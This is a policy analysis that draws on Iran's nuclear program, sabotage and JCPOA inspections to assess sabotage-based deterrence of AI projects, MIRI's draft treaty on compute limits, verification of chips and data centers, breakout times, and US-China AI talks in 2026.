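Several states could be in Israel's position in a race for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war to losing all hope of catching up. If Russia quietly damaged an American training run, Washington might well blame China. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could make such mistakes more likely by imitating another country's methods. American and Chinese negotiators could promise each other restraint, but they could not promise it for other countries.

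Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal may also have limited effects, which is another drawback of secrecy for the attacker. The history of Natanz fits this well. The hidden attack broke about 1,000 machines, while the open one broke far more and began a war.

### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

The largest difference between this history and MAIM is that Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors. Iran could fire at American bases and close the Strait of Hormuz, but it could not threaten to destroy American cities. The United States and China can each threaten to destroy the other's cities.

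Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect nuclear weapons to deter the saboteur as well. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Even a Chinese government that feared American superintelligence might accept that danger rather than risk starting a war by attacking a data center. AI projects also have far more sites to attack than Iran's nuclear program, which had three main enrichment sites. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

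Smaller attacks look more feasible. Mueller thinks that both countries' nuclear arsenals would discourage large strikes, but that a limited or ambiguous attack below some uncertain threshold would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. A threat to retaliate in kind might not prevent such an attack, since a state that is losing the race could accept damage to its own weaker projects in exchange for damage to the leader's. Iran's experience suggests that limited attacks would delay AI projects only briefly. An attack that spread further than planned would also involve two nuclear powers, a risk that the United States and Israel did not face at Natanz in 2009.

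Sabotage of Iran also had some legal and diplomatic cover that MAIM would lack. The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching, and the IAEA's board had reported it for breaking its safeguards agreement. No comparable body has forbidden anyone to train an AI model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but states would need time to agree on such a norm, and until then the target would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

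The case for taking these risks depends on what superintelligence could do. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI probably could not guarantee a disarming strike against a well-protected nuclear force. Planners could never test such a strike, and the defender could answer with decoys, concealment and other ways to deliver a bomb. If he is right, a state that fell behind would still be safe from conquest and would have much less reason to attack. Mueller cautions that leaders act on what they believe. An exaggerated fear of a rival's AI could therefore start a war, much as false beliefs about Iraq's weapons helped start one in 2003.

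China might also have a reason not to sabotage American AI projects. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans reach advanced AI first and then copy it, relying on espionage and on their own ability to put the technology to use. Sabotage could then deprive China of a model it hoped to steal, whereas Israel had no use for Iran's centrifuges and lost nothing by breaking them.

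## What Iran's case says about verifying limits on AI

Supporters of MAIM hope that threats of sabotage will lead to inspections, while others want inspections without the threats. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis have both suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. That is a fair warning about loose uses of the analogy, but the JCPOA allows a stricter comparison because it set numerical limits and paired most of them with a way to check them.

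The closest counterpart for AI is a draft treaty from MIRI, set out in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) or the equivalent computing capacity outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

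| Subject | JCPOA | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, the surplus in monitored storage | At most 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
| Level | Enrichment to 3.67 per cent | Training runs of at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| Supply chain | Monitoring of uranium ore and centrifuge parts | Tracking of new chips from the factory |
| Research | Limits on testing advanced centrifuges | Bans on research that advances toward superintelligence |
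| Hidden sites | Access within 24 days | Intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections |

The JCPOA also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg of hexafluoride. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, but weights are much harder to limit.

### Chips, data centers and model weights

Chips may be easier to track than centrifuges. Miles Brundage, who works on AI verification, points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the chip industry depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and one Dutch supplier of chip-making machines, ASML. Iran could make its own centrifuge rotors in a workshop at Karaj, but no country could set up an advanced chip factory so discreetly. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to track. Inspectors in Iran started from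 the country's own list of rotors, and an AI agreement would likewise depend on an initial count of chips that some owners had reason to falsify. Scher and colleagues would check that count against sales records, electricity use and intelligence.

Any competent laboratory that tests a uranium sample will get the same answer about whether it is enriched to 3.67 per cent or 60 per cent. The amount of computing used to train an AI model is harder to check afterward, because no instrument can measure it from the finished model. A limit on capability would have to rely on tests, which can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) illustrates the problem with two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned one and allowed the other, and inspectors told them apart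 by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. According to the paper, AI has no comparable measurement that experts would all accept.

Safeguards on uranium also rely on the fact that it can't vanish or be copied, so a shortfall in a plant's accounts is evidence of diversion. When Iran shipped out 11 tonnes of enriched uranium in 2015, it no longer had them. Copying a model's weights, however, leaves the original intact. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a drive that a person can carry. A government could hand over its best model under an agreement, and nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy.

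Weights and algorithms take up very little physical space, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose tracking computing instead. As a partial remedy for theft, they suggest that developers could encrypt a model so that only monitored chips could run it, making a stolen copy useless elsewhere. That would work only for models that developers had kept secret. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which each took four or five times the computing that MIRI's draft would allow.

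### Finding a site and knowing what it does

Iran's case fits a longer pattern in nuclear inspection. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the IAEA's original safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants, though in each case other states discovered the weapons program, or the government running it gave it up, before it produced a bomb. He found no known major failures in states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol. That record is encouraging about the inspectors' methods, but it doesn't cover states that refuse the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2006 and again in 2021.

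For AI the difficulty is probably reversed, since inspectors could find a large data center more easily than they could learn what its chips were computing. Baker and colleagues, whose work is a RAND working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, propose six kinds of check:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
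- sensors that compare power use with the work a company has declared
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

According to the RAND paper, each of the six kinds of verification could eventually verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide backup. The three that rely on people could start fairly soon. The other three depend on hardware that engineers have yet to build or test properly, and the paper expects determined states to get around that hardware until they do. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, because catching smaller ones would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

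The paper also warns that a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part. A government that wanted to cheat could hide a data center or misuse a declared one, and would choose whichever was safer. Suppose that the three checks that rely on people each have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a hidden data center, but only a 20 per cent chance of noticing misuse of a declared one. If the checks are independent, all three would miss the hidden site 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) and the misuse 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Better methods of finding hidden sites would not catch this government, because it would misuse a declared one. The JCPOA had an advantage here, because Iran would have had to hide a whole chain of activities at once.

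Research into better algorithms would be the hardest activity to monitor. Like the Amad Plan, it would come to light mainly through people who knew of it, so Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Iran claimed, without public evidence, that the IAEA's interviews had helped assassins. AI researchers might have the same fear, since an inspectorate that interviewed the leading ones would also be compiling a list of them.

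### Whether 24 days would be soon enough

The JCPOA let Iran delay inspectors' access to a site for up to 24 days. That was tolerable for detecting enriched uranium, because its traces survive cleaning, but much less so for detecting tests with conventional explosives.

After 24 days, it would still be fairly easy to establish that a hidden data center had existed. Its owner would struggle to remove thousands of chips, their power lines and their cooling equipment without being seen by satellite. But a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions, and the owner could delete the logs and copy the weights elsewhere within hours. Electricity bills might still show that something large had run there, but not what it was.

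Inspectors would therefore need to record the computing as it happened, much as instruments at Natanz continuously measured the enrichment of the gas. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have constant physical access to chips until better devices exist. The ban on chemical weapons offers a stricter precedent than the JCPOA for inspecting undeclared sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the ban, can begin a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of notice, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*.

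### Breakout time for AI

The JCPOA's breakout time of about a year left room for the three months or so that an access dispute and the return of UN sanctions could take. The same condition applies to any limit on AI:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{breakout}} = \frac{W}{N \times s}$$

$W$ is the computing needed for a dangerous model, $N$ is the number of chips a violator can use and $s$ is each chip's computing speed. The table assumes that an H100 sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that the chips work together without loss, which overstates how fast a violator could compute. The last column assumes, only for illustration, that a dangerous model needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

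| H100s | Time to reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> | Computing done in 24 days, against the limit | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 3 per cent | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 2 times | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 21 times | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 207 times | 4 months |

The first row suggests why a limit of 16 chips could work. The last row shows that a large declared data center could break the training limit in an afternoon, before anyone could meet to discuss it. Developers have already trained many models beyond that limit, so breaking it would not in itself be a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The gap between the legal limit and a dangerous amount of training gives other governments time to respond, as the gap between 3.67 and 90 per cent enrichment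 did with uranium.

Better technology shortens that time for both enrichment and AI. Once the operator has chosen the waste assay, physics fixes the separative work needed for a bomb. Better centrifuges do that work faster, so Iran's experience with the IR-6 meant a revived JCPOA could no longer provide a full year. Counting chips in H100 equivalents accounts for the same kind of improvement in AI hardware. But better algorithms reduce $W$ itself, and chip counts don't account for that.

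If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, the dangerous amount would fall in three years from 10<sup>27</sup> operations to about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and 100,000 H100s would reach it in about two weeks instead of four months. A 24-day wait for access would then be longer than the breakout time. The violator could also save some of the work by starting from an existing model, as Iran could by starting from low-enriched uranium.

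Brundage suggests that some dangerous steps might take only "hours, minutes, or even seconds". For example, he thinks a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. He calls such short breakout times plausible but not self-evident, and says the most dangerous activities may take months. If he is right about the fastest steps, a procedure that waits for diplomats could not prevent them.

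### Expiry dates, snapback and rewards

The JCPOA was set to loosen over time, with limits ending after 10 or 15 years. A limit on AI training would have to tighten over time to keep breakout time constant. If the computing needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would have to fall to about 10<sup>21</sup> in ten years. Sixteen H100s could do that much in 17 hours, so inspectors would have to watch very small groups of chips.

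*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research that produces such gains. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could hold off a given capability indefinitely. They think verification should keep governments informed about the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defenses before others catch up. If they are right, an AI agreement needs a plan for what happens when the limits stop working. The JCPOA's parties did not agree on a successor to its limits.

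Snapback worked because UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The closest technical equivalent is offline licensing, one of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues list. A chip would need a new digital permit after a set amount of computing. Iran's centrifuges kept spinning after it cut back inspections in 2021, whereas licensed chips would stop unless someone issued new permits.

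The scheme would need someone to issue the permits. If Washington alone could withhold them, it could shut down China's AI industry over an unrelated dispute, and Beijing would not accept that. If both had to agree before withholding a permit, each could protect its own violations, which is the veto problem that snapback was designed to avoid. If each had to approve the other's permits, either could shut down the other's industry. Snapback avoided this problem because Iran had no vote that could stop it. Two equal powers would probably have to accept a weaker penalty, such as the right to stop complying once the other side has been caught violating the agreement.

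Countries also need a reward for complying. For smaller countries, Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to computing for permitted uses. For the United States and China, the main reward would be the other's restraint. Washington could also relax its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Baker and colleagues note that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some of these bans. As with sanctions relief, a president could stop future sales with a signature, but couldn't easily take back chips that had already arrived, which would favor the buyer.

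Wasil concludes more generally from the IAEA's record that inspectors supply facts governments can't easily get otherwise, but that enforcement depends on the major powers. He bases this partly on *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of five security agreements that he wrote with others. Those powers can leave an agreement, as the United States left the JCPOA, or protect a violator, as Russia protected Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. In November 2024 Wasil wrote that the JCPOA had not fully dissolved. It has since dissolved, even though inspectors had documented nearly every breach of its uranium limits, which supports both of his conclusions.

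### Inspecting sites that may be attacked

Brundage wrote his essay while bombs were falling on Iran in June 2025. He noted that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet they had not prevented the attack. Governments disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not settle. AI inspectors could likewise confirm how many chips a company has while rivals still disagree about what it plans to do with them.

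Baker argued in 2023 that secrecy about locations need not prevent an agreement, since nearly all countries disclose their nuclear power sites and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But those two countries could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, whereas Iran could not, and aircraft bombed plants it had declared. Baker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an adversary could use declarations of data centers to choose targets, and they suggest deterrence and shielding as remedies. The United States and China could use these remedies, but a smaller country that joined an agreement would be closer to Iran's position. Smaller countries would have particular reason to worry about MIRI's draft, because it provides for disrupting dangerous projects if other pressure fails.

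In one respect, inspection would expose a data center less than it exposed Iran's uranium. Iran can move its uranium containers, so an inspector who finds them gives an attacker new information, whereas satellites can already see a large data center. The sensitive facts about a data center are what it is computing and how far the work has advanced, and some of the proposed technology could conceal these. For example, a test could run on the developer's own chips and report only whether the model had passed. A pass would reveal much less to an attacker than the IAEA's quarterly centrifuge counts did, though a failure would still identify the data center as a target.

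Monitoring devices would also create a new opportunity for sabotage. Grossi dismissed Iran's suggestion that a foreign power had hacked the IAEA's cameras at Karaj, but a device that reads the traffic between AI chips would be far more intrusive than a camera. Baker and colleagues want both sides to examine each device in advance, and list the devices' security among the unsolved problems.

If a monitored site were attacked anyway, inspectors would probably leave, as the IAEA's did in 2025 and 2026. If the chips needed permits that expire, the surviving ones would then stop working, which would limit what the owner could do unobserved. But the shutdown would also punish the victim of the attack, which is a strong reason to refuse such permits. A promise not to attack monitored sites would make both inspections and permits easier to accept, but Iran had no such promise from Israel in June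 2025.

### Where official talks stand

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's draft, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also provide for a channel to report AI incidents, but neither mentions inspections or limits on AI development.

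On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the United States and China expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange may be the most useful part for any later agreement, because a limit on capability needs tests that both countries accept. Fujimoto and Benz would class it as a confidence-building measure, which reduces risk through openness rather than agreed limits. Baker's history gives some reason to value such measures, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But in that history the shock of Iraq's hidden program also persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. Agreements can also lapse, as New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads,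 did in February 2026.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Acton blamed vague wording for the collapse of Iran's suspension in 2003, and this pledge has no agreed public wording. It would also be unusually hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch.

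In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened to respond. Trump said at the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
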